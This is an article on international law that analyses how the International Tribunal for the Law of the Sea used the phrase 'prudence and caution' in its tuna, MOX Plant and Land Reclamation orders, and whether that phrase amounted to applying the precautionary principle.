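# "Prudence and caution" and the precautionary principle at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea

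## Provisional measures and the precautionary principle

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) is a court in Hamburg that hears disputes under the Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a treaty with rules for fishing, navigation, seabed mining and pollution at sea (United Nations, 1982). In July 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the Tribunal for provisional measures, which are binding orders that preserve a situation until the dispute is decided. They wanted Japan to stop its experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna, a stock that all three countries agreed was severely depleted. They also asked that the parties act consistently with the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat.

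The judges restricted the fishing on 27 August, four weeks after the requests arrived. But in ITLOS's order in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999), the words "precautionary principle" appear only where the judges report what the applicants had claimed and requested. In their own reasoning, the judges wrote that the parties should "act with prudence and caution", and they did not explain the change of words. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the Tribunal applied the principle under another name or declined to endorse it. States can cite the order as an example of an international court acting on precaution as law only if the Tribunal applied the principle.

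### What article 290 allows

Article 290 of UNCLOS gives the Tribunal the power to order provisional measures. Under paragraph 1, a court with a dispute before it may prescribe any measures "which it considers appropriate under the circumstances" to preserve the rights of the parties or to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment". The measures last until the final decision, and the court can prescribe them only if a party asks and both sides have had a chance to be heard.

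The environmental purpose is unusual, since the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, mentions only the rights of the parties. Thomas Mensah, who presided over the tuna cases as the Tribunal's President, argued in *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (2002) that the Tribunal may act on the environmental ground even when no right of the applicant is in danger. He wrote that the judges took up that ground in the tuna cases on their own initiative, treating the conservation of fish as part of protecting the marine environment.

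Paragraph 5 applies when a body other than ITLOS will decide the dispute but has not been formed yet. States can choose in advance which court will hear their UNCLOS disputes. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had chosen none, so the treaty sent them to an Annex VII tribunal, an arbitral panel that the parties have to assemble for the case. If the parties cannot agree within two weeks on who should order provisional measures to prevent damage in the meantime, ITLOS may do so if it considers that the panel would prima facie (on a first look) have jurisdiction and "that the urgency of the situation so requires".

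The jurisdiction test is a low bar, as the tuna cases show. ITLOS found that the arbitral panel would probably have jurisdiction, but the panel heard full argument and concluded that it did not. Mensah insists that this did not overrule the Tribunal, since the two bodies were answering different questions on different amounts of evidence, and he is surely right. But the panel never reached the merits, so the cases left only an interim order, with no ruling on whether Japan had broken the law or whether the precautionary principle formed part of that law.

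Urgency is where disputed science enters. Paragraph 1 does not mention it at all, although, as the legal scholar Nigel Bankes notes, lawyers generally understand it to be a requirement there too. Paragraph 5 makes it explicit and, on Mensah's reading, shortens the clock: the harm has to threaten before the arbitral panel has formed, which may be a matter of months, and not merely before it gives judgment. (The tuna measures themselves were to last until the panel's decision.)

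Mensah describes how probable the harm must be in three different ways within a single paragraph. The Tribunal must ask whether harm "is likely to occur", conclude that the damage "would occur", and be satisfied that some harm "might occur". These tests differ greatly when scientists disagree about the state of a fish stock. A court can act on contested science without any special doctrine if it is enough that harm might occur, but if the applicant has to show that harm is likely, a court that acts without that showing needs some further justification, most obviously the precautionary principle. Much of the argument over the tuna order depends on which test the judges had in mind.

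Paragraph 6 of article 290 makes provisional measures binding by stating that the parties "shall comply promptly" with them. UNCLOS empowers courts and tribunals to "prescribe" measures, whereas the Statute of the International Court of Justice empowers that court to "indicate" them. Lawyers disagreed about whether the International Court's measures were binding until its LaGrand judgment of 2001. Judge Laing drew the same contrast between the two verbs in a 1998 opinion published with an earlier ITLOS order, and Mensah reports that nobody has ever doubted the binding force of article 290 measures.

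Under article 89 of its Rules, the Tribunal may prescribe measures that differ "in whole or in part" from those requested. In 1999, the applicants wanted a cap on Japan's catch, but the Tribunal capped the catches of all three countries. Because the judges did not have to grant or refuse each requested item, the absence of a requested phrase from the final measures is weak evidence that they rejected it.

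### Rio Principle 15

UNCLOS does not mention a precautionary principle. States concluded the treaty ten years before the Rio de Janeiro conference that produced the best-known wording of the idea, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its first sentence commits states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". The second sets out the main rule, that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

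That sentence has three parts: a threat, an uncertainty and a response. The threat must be serious or irreversible, which excludes small harms and harms that people can easily repair. The drafters did not specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat, but someone must produce some, or the principle would apply to every fear anyone expressed.

The important word in Principle 15's phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" is "full". The principle rules out only the argument that governments should wait until the science is settled. An opponent can still argue that the measure costs too much or would not work, or that the supposed threat is far-fetched.

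The text does not require states to respond by halting an activity. Depending on the case, a monitoring scheme, a smaller quota or a complete ban could be a cost-effective measure. The reference to capabilities lets poorer states do less.

Some people use "the precautionary principle" to mean a stronger rule that reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry on a risky activity has to show that it is safe enough. Principle 15 contains no such rule.

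In the tuna dispute, lawyers who agreed that the precautionary principle applied could still disagree about who should win, depending on which version they meant. Japan argued that its experimental fishing posed no further threat to the stock, and that it needed the programme to estimate more reliably how well the stock could recover. Under the Rio wording, doubt about recovery would not excuse a delay in limiting catches, but Australia and New Zealand would still have to point to a serious threat. With the burden reversed, Japan would have had to prove its case before it started fishing, even though it planned to gather the evidence through that fishing.

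### Principle, approach and custom

The applicants in 1999 used the word "principle", although the Rio drafters had written "approach". Many authors use the words interchangeably, and there is no accepted distinction between them. Governments that prefer "approach" tend to do so because it suggests a flexible way of making policy that is hard to litigate, whereas "principle" suggests a rule that a court might enforce against them. The choice of word therefore has some diplomatic importance, but it does little to determine what a state has to do.

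It matters much more whether precaution has become customary international law. Customary rules arise from general practice accepted as law and bind states without a treaty. The Rio Declaration is not a treaty and is not binding in itself. The International Law Commission is the UN's expert body for codifying international law. Its *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) treats texts from intergovernmental conferences, such as the Declaration, as aids that may help to establish that a rule exists and what it contains, but not as a source of law.

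A state that wants to rely on precaution before an UNCLOS court therefore needs a legal basis for doing so, and two are plausible. Article 293 directs the court to apply the treaty together with "other rules of international law not incompatible with this Convention". If precaution is customary international law, it applies through that clause, and a state could also invoke it under other treaties and before other courts. Alternatively, the court can use precaution to interpret duties already in the treaty, such as the duty to cooperate in conserving tuna, without deciding whether precaution is custom.

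Australia and New Zealand relied on the second route, alleging that Japan had failed in its obligations under UNCLOS "having regard to the requirements of the precautionary principle", although they also alleged breaches of customary rules in more general terms. The Tribunal could thus have let precaution shape its order without deciding whether any state outside the case was bound by it. Debate about the order often confuses whether the judges reasoned in a precautionary way with whether they recognised a binding rule, though they could have done the first without the second.

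### How much authority each text has

Many sources discuss what "prudence and caution" meant, but their authority varies greatly, and even the best are only evidence of general law. International law has no system of binding precedent, as the International Law Commission confirmed in the draft conclusions it adopted on first reading in 2026. Courts may follow earlier decisions on similar points, and the weight a decision deserves depends on factors such as the quality of its reasoning, the level of agreement behind it, and how states received it. In its commentary to an earlier version, *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2024), the Commission included both provisional measures and advisory opinions among the "decisions" that can help to determine a rule.

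The operative part of an order, which lists the numbered measures the court prescribes, has the highest authority. The parties must obey it, but under article 296 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a decision binds only those parties and only in that dispute. The tuna measures therefore would not bind a fisherman from a fourth country, or Japan in a dispute about whales.

The recitals come next and give the reasons for the measures. They represent the Tribunal's collective view, and one of them contains the phrase "prudence and caution". But ITLOS recorded votes only on the operative paragraphs. Twenty-two judges sat in the tuna cases, and the order does not show how many of them understood the phrase in each way, or whether some accepted it because colleagues could read it differently.

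Separate opinions fill part of that gap, though each gives only the reasons of the judge or judges who signed it. In 1999, thirteen of the twenty-two judges signed a declaration or opinion. The other nine, including Mensah, attached no reasons of their own, and the order records only how they voted on the operative paragraphs. Judges often write separately because the majority would not include something they wanted in the order. An opinion that emphasizes precaution may therefore explain the order, or it may record what its author failed to have included.

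Advisory opinions answer legal questions outside any dispute and bind no one, so they rank below the rest as authority on what happened in 1999. They should arguably rank higher on general law, because each is the considered view of a whole court or chamber on a point of law. Oyarzabal (2023), a member of the Commission, called such opinions a key part of the International Court's function even though they are not binding. In *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011), a chamber of the Tribunal listed the precautionary approach among the direct obligations of states that sponsor seabed mining. That was better evidence of the law in 2011 than any single judge's opinion, but it is weaker evidence of what a mostly different bench meant in 1999.

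Scholarship, which lawyers call "teachings", comes last. It carries most weight where experts from different legal systems agree. Oyarzabal also warned against overemphasising the role of judgments and scholarship in developing the law. Mensah's article is unusual because it formally counts as scholarship but comes from the judge who chaired the deliberations.

### Three readings of "prudence and caution"

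Two rival readings have dominated the debate, and a third deserves equal attention:

1. Application without the name. The judges did what Principle 15 requires and left the label off.
2. Deliberate avoidance. The judges knew that the principle's legal status was contested and chose words that committed them to nothing.
3. The ordinary caution of interim relief. The judges did what any court does when a party asks it to freeze a situation before the facts are in, and no environmental doctrine was involved.

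A court can act on the content of a principle while declining to rule on its legal status. If the Tribunal did so in 1999, those who say it applied the precautionary principle and those who say it avoided the principle are both partly right. The two readings conflict only if the judges also meant to avoid the principle's content.

The best evidence that the Tribunal applied the precautionary principle would be reasoning that bases restraint directly on scientific doubt, especially if the judges imposed limits that they could not have justified on an ordinary showing of likely harm. Confirmation from judges who voted with the majority would also help, as would later decisions in which the Tribunal itself described the tuna order as an instance of precaution.

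Showing that the Tribunal avoided the principle requires evidence of intention, which is harder to find because judges deliberate in secret. Oversight is not a credible explanation, since the applicants named the principle in their requests of 30 July and again in their final submissions on 20 August. But the Tribunal could choose its own measures, so its silence could have had several causes. A judge's statement that the principle's status was too unsettled to decide, or that the case did not require a decision, would be much stronger evidence of avoidance. If the Tribunal made the same substitution in a later case, after a party had again invoked the principle by name, that would also suggest avoidance.

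Mensah provides the best support for the third reading. As he describes it, interim relief already looks a lot like Principle 15. The court faces a "reasonable risk" of serious and irreversible prejudice, does not yet know the facts, and imposes a limited restraint. Such orders are exceptional because the court must also consider that the restrained party may turn out to have been within its rights. His article explains both the tuna order and the 2001 order in the MOX Plant case without using the word "precautionary". The MOX Plant case was a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant, and the Tribunal again used "prudence and caution" in its order. Mensah's omission is striking because he was President of the 1999 bench, though a survey of procedure was perhaps not the place to discuss precaution, and he was hardly free to disclose what his colleagues had said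 in private.

The kind of uncertainty involved could distinguish ordinary caution from real application of the principle. In most interim proceedings, the court is uncertain because it has not yet heard the evidence. The doubt about the tuna stock was scientific, and a full trial might not have resolved it. A court applying Principle 15 has reason to carry its caution into the final judgment, whereas a court relying on ordinary interim caution does not. The arbitral panel might have tested this distinction if it had found jurisdiction. Without such a test, the Tribunal's use of "prudence and caution" in other cases can help. If it also uses the phrase in disputes without contested science, such as those over an arrested ship or a maritime boundary, the third reading becomes considerably more plausible. If it uses the phrase only for uncertain environmental harm, application of the principle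 becomes the better explanation.

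## What the Tribunal's orders say

Southern bluefin tuna are highly migratory, so no government can conserve the stock by limiting only its own boats. Australia, Japan and New Zealand concluded a convention in 1993 and set up a joint commission, where they agreed on a catch limit for each country. In 1998 Japan ran a pilot experimental fishing programme without the agreement of the other two, and it planned further programmes for 1999, 2000 and 2001. Australia and New Zealand complained that this catch came on top of Japan's agreed allocation.

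Japan's lawyers argued that the dispute was about science rather than law. They asked the Tribunal to refuse the requests or, failing that, to send all three countries back to negotiations for six months and leave any remaining disagreement to a panel of independent scientists. At three days of hearings in August 1999, the applicants called John Beddington of Imperial College London as an expert, and Japan's lawyer cross-examined him. The judges issued their order a week later. They answered Japan's argument in one sentence, saying that the differences "also concern points of law".

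### The reasons for the tuna order

An ITLOS order is a series of numbered recitals, most of them a single clause beginning "Considering that". This form lets judges state one proposition after another without explaining how they connect. In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), all the reasoning about the fish takes up sixteen such clauses. Lawyers can still argue about what the judges meant, in large part because of this form.

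In recital 71, the judges first recorded the parties' agreement that the stock was depleted and at its lowest level in history, and that this was "a cause for serious biological concern". They then noted the disagreement over Japan's programme, whose catch, in the applicants' view, could endanger the existence of the stock. They added that commercial fishing would continue through 1999 and beyond, and that catches by countries outside the 1993 convention had grown considerably since 1996.

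In recital 77, the Tribunal said that the parties should "act with prudence and caution" in order to protect the stock from serious harm through effective conservation measures. It did not define "prudence" or "caution", cite any authority for them or indicate how much evidence of harm would call for them. It addressed the recital to all three countries, although only Japan was conducting experimental fishing.

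The judges turned to scientific uncertainty only afterwards, in recital 79, and described it more narrowly than many summaries suggest. They found uncertainty "regarding measures to be taken to conserve the stock", and no agreement on whether the existing measures had improved matters. The doubt they recorded in their own voice was about the remedy, since everyone accepted that the stock was in a terrible state. Before the hearing began, the parties had therefore conceded most of the serious threat that Principle 15 requires, but they still contested how much Japan's extra fishing would add to the danger.

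Recital 80 is the closest the judges came to the reasoning of Principle 15. They wrote that, although the Tribunal "cannot conclusively assess the scientific evidence presented by the parties", measures should follow "as a matter of urgency" to preserve the parties' rights and "avert further deterioration" of the stock. Under this reasoning, as under Principle 15, doubt is not a reason to wait. But any court that has to rule within four weeks could say that it cannot conclusively assess the evidence. The order does not show whether the judges acted because of a gap in the science (recital 79) or because they had too little time to assess the evidence (recital 80).

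The judges made no finding on how likely Japan's programme was to damage the stock, or on whether damage would come before the arbitral panel had formed. Japan's representative had given a "clear commitment" on 19 August that the 1999 programme would end by 31 August, four days after the order. The judges noted this commitment and that Japan had promised nothing about later years. So the urgency they found had to come from future fishing seasons or from the general condition of the stock.

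The Tribunal restrained fishing without expressly finding that harm was likely, which is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that it applied the content of the precautionary principle. The judges may have thought it obvious that catches above the agreed limits would hurt a stock at its historic low, and seen no need to say so. They also relied on the rights of Australia and New Zealand, which excess catches could infringe even if the stock was unharmed.

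In recital 85 the judges concluded that "for the above reasons" provisional measures were "appropriate under the circumstances", the wording of article 290. Recital 77 is therefore one of the reasons for the measures. It is unclear how much weight the judges gave it compared with the agreed state of the stock or the lack of a commitment from Japan.

### Five requests and six measures

Australia and New Zealand submitted identical lists of five measures. Here is each request with what the Tribunal did about it:

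1. Japan should immediately stop its unilateral experimental fishing. The Tribunal ordered all three countries to refrain from any experimental fishing that involved a catch, unless the other two agreed or the country counted the fish against its annual quota (20 votes to 2).
2. Japan should keep to its last agreed allocation, minus what it had caught experimentally in 1998 and 1999. The Tribunal held all three countries to their last agreed allocations unless they agreed otherwise: 5,265 tonnes a year for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand. They had to take account of the 1999 experimental catch, but the judges did not mention the catch of 1998 (18 votes to 4).
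3. The parties should "act consistently with the precautionary principle" in fishing for the tuna until the dispute was settled. No measure corresponds to this request.
4. The parties should do nothing to aggravate or extend the dispute, or make it harder to resolve. The Tribunal granted this in slightly shorter form (20 votes to 2).
5. The parties should do nothing to prejudice their rights in carrying out the arbitral panel's eventual decision. The Tribunal granted this too, again with small changes (20 votes to 2).

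The judges added two measures that the applicants had not sought at this stage. The three countries should resume negotiations without delay (21 votes to 1), and should make further efforts to reach agreement with other states and fishing entities that caught the tuna (20 votes to 2). The first measure resembles Japan's fallback request, but leaves out the six-month limit and the panel of scientists that Japan had asked for.

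The judges used "shall" in the first four measures and "should" in the two about negotiation and fishing by others. The Tribunal "prescribes" all six, so article 290 covers them all. But where the judges wrote only that a state should make further efforts, it would be hard to show that the state had broken the measure.

The Tribunal allowed Japan to continue its experimental fishing as long as the catch counted towards its limit of 6,065 tonnes, and it limited the applicants' fleets too. The three limits add up to 11,750 tonnes, which is the total the countries had last agreed, not a safe catch the Tribunal had worked out for a depleted stock. A court that only wanted to hold the situation steady would have picked the same numbers, which supports the view that the order reflects the ordinary caution of interim relief. However, the applicants had not asked for stricter limits, apart from the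 deductions from Japan's share.

In request 3, the applicants asked for the parties to "act consistently with the precautionary principle", and in recital 77 the judges wrote that the parties should "act with prudence and caution". The subject and verb are the same, so it looks very much as if someone took the request, replaced its legal term with two everyday nouns and moved it from the binding measures to the reasons.

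The judges may have left the request out of the measures because a duty to act consistently with a principle is too vague for an order that states must obey and report on, and because the catch limits already made the idea definite. This explains the new wording in the recital less convincingly, since the judges could have named the principle there without creating any duty. Vagueness also did not stop them from prescribing "further efforts" to reach agreement with other fishing nations.

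The votes show only which measures each judge supported. Judges Zhao, Yamamoto, Vukas and Warioba opposed the catch limits, and Judge Vukas voted against every other paragraph as well. Judge Eiriksson opposed only the two general measures, about aggravating the dispute and prejudicing the panel's decision. But several judges discussed the wording of recital 77 in opinions attached to the order. In 2000 the arbitral panel ruled that it lacked jurisdiction, which left the question of precaution open.

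### The MOX Plant order

Two years later, Ireland asked the Tribunal to stop an activity before it had begun. The United Kingdom had authorised a plant at Sellafield, across the Irish Sea, to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a nuclear fuel that contains plutonium. The operator was due to start the plant around 20 December 2001. Ireland began arbitration in October, then asked ITLOS to suspend the authorisation or otherwise keep the plant from operating, and to stop the associated movements of radioactive material through British waters.

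Ireland used the precautionary principle as an argument but, unlike Australia and New Zealand, did not ask for a measure that named it. The judges summarised the argument in recital 71 of ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001). Ireland contended that the principle put the burden on the United Kingdom to show that no harm would arise from the plant, which is the strong version of precaution. It also argued that the principle "might usefully inform the assessment by the Tribunal of the urgency" of the measures. This much more modest claim would only have required the judges to keep uncertainty in mind when they asked whether the matter could wait.

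Ireland also argued that starting the plant was close to irreversible, because once plutonium had entered the system, stopping the supply would not restore the earlier position. The United Kingdom denied this, though it conceded that decommissioning would be technically and financially difficult. It said the risk of pollution, if any, was "infinitesimally small". In recital 75 the judges recorded its argument that Ireland had supplied no proof of serious harm and that the precautionary principle had no application "on the facts of this case". This argument, as the judges reported it, was about evidence, so they could have accepted it without deciding whether the principle was law.

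The United Kingdom also promised at the hearing that the plant would cause no additional sea transports of radioactive material to or from Sellafield. It said that before October 2002 no MOX fuel would leave the plant, and no spent fuel would arrive at the neighbouring THORP plant under contracts for conversion into MOX fuel. The judges placed these assurances on record.

In the next recital, 81, the judges refused to suspend anything because they did not find that the urgency of the situation required Ireland's measures "in the short period before the constitution" of the arbitral panel. They did not say whether the plant was dangerous. Nor did they ask whether the United Kingdom had proved it safe, which they would have had to do if they had accepted Ireland's argument about the burden of proof. The order is therefore decent evidence against the strong version of precaution at the interim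 stage, though it is hardly a reasoned rejection. It is weaker evidence against the modest version, since a judge could take uncertainty seriously and still let the plant operate for a few weeks, with no extra shipments, until the panel could consider the matter.

In recital 82, the judges went on to describe the duty to cooperate as "a fundamental principle in the prevention of pollution of the marine environment" under both UNCLOS and general international law. In recital 84, they wrote that "prudence and caution require that Ireland and the United Kingdom cooperate" by exchanging information about the plant's risks or effects and devising ways to deal with them. The binding measure repeats this content without the phrase "prudence and caution", requiring the two countries to consult in order to exchange information, monitor risks or effects in the Irish Sea and devise measures, as appropriate,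 to prevent pollution.

In the 1999 order, "prudence and caution" described how the parties should behave. In the 2001 order, the phrase became the subject of the verb "require", so it served as a ground for a duty. The 2001 order was still milder, because it let the British plant open on schedule, whereas the 1999 order limited how much tuna fishermen could catch.

Recital 82 also makes the silence about precaution more noticeable. The judges classified the duty to cooperate as part of general international law, but did not say what status the precautionary principle had, although both sides had argued about it by name. This suggests that they chose their words deliberately. However, they may have left the principle's status open simply because they did not need to settle it. They needed the duty to cooperate to justify a measure, and they could decide Ireland's main request on urgency alone.

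The Tribunal also probably did not repeat the phrase by accident, because a comparison of the lists of judges shows that eighteen of the twenty-one who decided the MOX case had sat in the tuna cases. The vote for the cooperation measure was unanimous and included Judge Vukas, who had opposed every measure in 1999. The returning judges knew the phrase and its history when they used it again, but evidence of what they meant by it has to come from their separate opinions.

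### The Land Reclamation order

The phrase came up again in 2003, when Malaysia complained that Singapore was reclaiming land in and around the Straits of Johor, the channel between the two countries. Malaysia asked for four measures: a suspension of the works near the boundary or in waters Malaysia claimed, full information about the works, a proper opportunity to comment, and negotiations. According to ITLOS's *Land Reclamation in and around the Straits of Johor* (2003), Malaysia argued that the precautionary principle must guide how states carry out their environmental obligations under UNCLOS. Singapore replied that the circumstances left no room for applying the principle to provisional measures.

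Before the judges ruled, Singapore had conceded most points. It undertook to provide information, to hear Malaysia's comments and to negotiate, and it accepted a jointly funded study by independent experts. The most sensitive part of the project was Area D, at the island of Pulau Tekong. Singapore promised to take no irreversible step towards building a stone wall around it until the experts had finished their study, which was due within a year. Malaysia said it claimed no veto over the works.

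The Tribunal also rejected Singapore's argument that the situation was not urgent because almost no time remained before the arbitral panel had to be in place. The deadline for the panel was 9 October, and the Tribunal issued its order on 8 October. The judges wrote that nothing in article 290 confines measures to the time before the panel exists, and that the length of that time does not necessarily determine whether a situation is urgent. The relevant period runs until the panel can change the measures itself. In the MOX case, by contrast, the Tribunal had given the short wait as part of its reason for refusing relief.

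The judges then linked "prudence and caution" to uncertain harm more directly than before. They observed that Singapore had not assessed how its works would affect waters under Malaysian jurisdiction, and that they could not rule out an adverse effect on the marine environment. According to the English press release (ITLOS, 2003), the works "may have adverse effects" and "for that reason" prudence and caution "require" the two countries to set up mechanisms for exchanging information and assessing the effects. The possibility of damage, together with the lack of an assessment, was enough to justify a duty to find out more.

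On the same basis, the judges went further and unanimously ordered Singapore not to carry out the works in any way that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment, taking particular account of the experts' reports. This measure binds only Singapore and covers harm that might occur. Of the three orders, this one has the reasoning closest to Principle 15, even though the judges again avoided naming the precautionary principle after a party had relied on it. They declined to suspend the works, but Singapore's promise about Area D had removed much of the need to do so.

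The three environmental disputes compare as follows.

| | Southern Bluefin Tuna (1999) | MOX Plant (2001) | Land Reclamation (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main requests** | Stop Japan's experimental fishing, reduce its catch, act consistently with the precautionary principle | Keep the plant from operating, stop related transports | Suspend the works, share information, hear comments, negotiate |
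| **Conceded before the order** | All sides: the stock is at its historic low. Japan: the 1999 programme ends by 31 August | United Kingdom: no additional sea transports, no MOX fuel exports before October 2002 | Singapore: information, negotiations, a joint study, no irreversible step towards a wall around Area D |
| **Whom the phrase addresses** | All three parties | Both parties | Both parties |
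| **Verb** | "should" | "require" | "require" |
| **What the Tribunal ordered** | Catch limits for all; experimental catches only by agreement or within quota; talks | Exchange information, monitor risks, devise measures against pollution | Expert study and exchange of information; Singapore must avoid methods that might cause serious harm |

In each case, "prudence and caution" applies to the applicants as well as the state whose activity worried them. A reversed burden of proof would fall on that state alone. So if the phrase expresses the precautionary principle, it expresses at most the mild version that states adopted at Rio.

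The Tribunal did not order stronger relief when it used the stronger verb either. The relief it ordered seems to have depended more on the facts the parties had conceded, the promises on record and the time at stake.

### A detained ship and a maritime boundary

The Tribunal also used the phrase in a dispute that did not begin as an environmental one, in its December 2010 order in the M/V Louisa case. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines wanted Spain to release a ship that the Spanish authorities had held since 2006, and argued, among other things, that the ship threatened the environment of the harbour where it lay. The judges wrote that the parties should act with prudence and caution to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. They recorded Spain's assurance that the port authorities were monitoring the ship, and prescribed no measures.

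In April 2015 a special chamber of the Tribunal used almost the same sentence in a boundary dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. Côte d'Ivoire wanted Ghana to suspend its oil operations in the disputed waters. The chamber refused to stop work in progress, partly because abandoned equipment could deteriorate and endanger the sea, but it required Ghana to prevent new drilling.

Neither of these two cases turned on a scientific controversy like the one about the tuna, which complicates the idea that the phrase belongs to disputes over uncertain science. But both times the judges applied the phrase to the danger to the sea, not to the detention of the ship or the position of the boundary. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the phrase expresses only the caution of any court asked for interim relief, because that caution would apply to a detained ship as much as to leaking fuel. The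 phrase can also have little effect on its own, since the Tribunal used it in the Louisa order while refusing the request completely.

### The French and English texts

The expressions "the precautionary principle" and "prudence and caution" look more alike in the French version of these orders than in the English. The French version of ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999) has "principe de précaution" in the applicants' third request and "avec prudence et précaution" in recital 77. A French reader could easily take the second as an allusion to the first.

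The word "précaution" in the French text of the tuna order proves very little, because the order's closing lines make only the English text authoritative. The French is also loose elsewhere. In recital 70, the English text describes the conservation of living resources as "an element" in protecting the marine environment, while the French has "un élément essentiel" (an essential element). The translator could also have chosen "précaution" for its sound.

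The French text of ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001) deserves more weight because the English and French texts of that order are equally authoritative. The judges used "principe de précaution" when reporting the arguments of Ireland and the United Kingdom, and "la prudence et la précaution exigent" when giving their own view in recital 84. Someone who believes that the Tribunal applied the principle can point out that the judges approved a text with the noun "précaution" in both places.

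But the same French text supports the opposite view at least as well. The judges used the full expression "principe de précaution" when describing the parties' positions, and only "précaution", an everyday French word for care, when they spoke for themselves. The French therefore makes the same distinction as the English, though less visibly.

The Land Reclamation order makes it very unlikely that the judges meant "précaution", in the French text of the 2001 MOX order, as a discreet reference to the principle. Where the English text of the Land Reclamation order has "prudence and caution require", the equally authoritative French text has "la circonspection et la prudence commandent", without "précaution". Nineteen of the judges on that bench had taken part in the MOX order. If they had chosen the word to refer to the principle, it would be odd for them to drop it two years later, in a case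 where a party had again invoked the principle. Most likely, different translators rendered the same English phrase differently.

The English and French texts of the MOX order, which are equally authoritative, also set different thresholds for urgency. This difference is less well known but may matter more. In recital 64, the judges explained what urgency means under article 290, paragraph 5. In English, the situation is urgent if action that prejudices a party's rights or causes serious harm to the marine environment "is likely to be taken" before the panel is formed. In French, it is enough that such acts could occur ("pourraient se produire") or that the environment could suffer ("pourrait subir") serious damage.

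A court that acts without finding that harm is likely would need something like the precautionary principle to justify doing so only under the English wording. The judges did not have to choose between the two wordings in 2001 because they were satisfied that Ireland's request could wait for the panel.

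## What the judges wrote separately in the tuna cases of 1999

Thirteen of the twenty-two judges explained their views in eight declarations and opinions attached to the tuna order. Lowe (2005), in *Advocating Judicial Activism*, thought it "something of an understatement" to speak of "the decision". Three judges who had voted for every measure wrote that precaution lay behind the order, or should have. A dissenting judge mentioned the precautionary principle, but only to say that the parties needed no reminder of it. The other four texts contain nothing about precaution, but some help explain why the order took the form it did.

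### Treves and the missing step

*Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* is mainly about urgency. Tullio Treves agreed with the measures but thought the Tribunal had not fully explained why they could not wait.

As part of his explanation, Treves argued that under paragraph 5 of article 290, a situation is not urgent if the arbitral panel, once formed, could order the same measures without any loss to the rights at stake. Mensah also described this short period before the panel forms. But on Treves's account, the period matters only for deciding whether ITLOS may order measures. Measures that pass the test can last until the panel's final judgment.

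Treves then considered how serious the harm must be. The International Court of Justice looks for irreparable damage to a party's rights. Article 290 also allows measures against "serious harm to the marine environment", and Treves thought this lower standard should apply even when a party is only defending its rights, provided those rights concern conservation. Australia and New Zealand were defending rights of that kind, so the test was serious harm to the tuna. He noted that the order was unclear on this, because in recital 77 the judges had mentioned serious harm as something for the parties to prevent, not as the standard for their own decision.

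Applying the test to the facts was harder. Treves wrote that a collapse of the stock in the months before the panel could act was "uncertain and unlikely". If only a collapse counted, the request would have failed. Treves instead found the urgency in "the stopping of a trend". He argued that each further decline was serious harm in itself, because the declines added up towards a collapse. An applicant can show much more easily that a stock will shrink a little more within months than that it will disappear. His reasoning also fits recital 80, where the judges aimed to "avert further deterioration" and did not mention collapse.

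Nobody disputed that the stock had been deteriorating for years, but scientists disagreed about whether it had recently begun to improve. If it had, there might be no decline left to stop. Treves responded to this uncertainty by arguing that the Tribunal had to assess urgency "in the light of prudence and caution", an approach "which may be called precautionary". He concluded that the urgency requirement was satisfied "only in the light of such precautionary approach".

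This sentence is the strongest support in the eight texts for the view that the Tribunal applied the precautionary principle without naming it. By using the word "only", a judge in the majority was saying that the applicants would have failed to show urgency without precaution.

Treves wanted the Tribunal to apply a precautionary approach to its own assessment of urgency. "I regret that this is not stated explicitly in the Order", he wrote. In his view, the Order only suggests such an approach, and recital 77 applies it to the parties' future conduct. That is different, because a government can tell its fleet to fish carefully without any judge having to treat an uncertain danger as urgent.

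### Whether precaution is inherent in interim relief

Treves said that he fully understood "the reluctance of the Tribunal" to decide whether the precautionary approach was binding custom, and pointed out that other courts had recently avoided the question too. He did not think the Tribunal needed to answer it. Provisional measures are meant to keep the situation from changing before the panel decides the merits. If a court waited for proof that the stock was declining, the stock might shrink before the panel ruled. A precautionary approach therefore seemed to him "inherent in the very notion of provisional measures". He added that in some languages the term for such measures refers to caution, as in the Italian *misure cautelari* and the Spanish *medidas precautorias*.

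Bernard Oxman (2013), in *Homage to Judge Tullio Treves*, described this as an attempt to avoid the larger issue of whether international law requires precaution. That seems fair, but the attempt might also make the larger issue matter less in these proceedings. If every request for provisional measures already involves precaution, an applicant gains little from proving that the precautionary principle exists.

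The point about languages is weak. The French text of the same order has *mesures conservatoires*, which suggests conservation, and the English "provisional" means only "temporary". Italian courts also use *misure cautelari* to freeze a debtor's assets, which has nothing to do with scientific doubt.

The argument from purpose is much better, but it is incomplete because a judge can't simply keep the facts unchanged when either choice will change something. Japan loses catches and perhaps the data it wanted if the Tribunal restricts its fishing, but the stock may shrink if the Tribunal does nothing. A generally cautious judge has reason to worry about both. To resolve doubt in favour of the fish, the judge needs a reason to treat damage to the stock as worse or harder to undo. Article 290 provides one by singling out serious harm to the marine environment, and Principle 15 would provide another,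 but the idea of interim relief alone does not.

Treves's argument, which relies partly on article 290, makes the precautionary principle mostly redundant at the interim stage of an UNCLOS case. It is close to reading "prudence and caution" as ordinary interim caution, except that Treves was willing to call such caution precautionary.

The principle would still matter once the panel reached the merits, where interim caution no longer applies. Treves also wrote that a precautionary approach by the parties in their future conduct was "of course" necessary. Unless he meant only their conduct until the panel's judgment, he must have had another basis for this, because caution in granting interim relief is a matter for the tribunal, not the parties.

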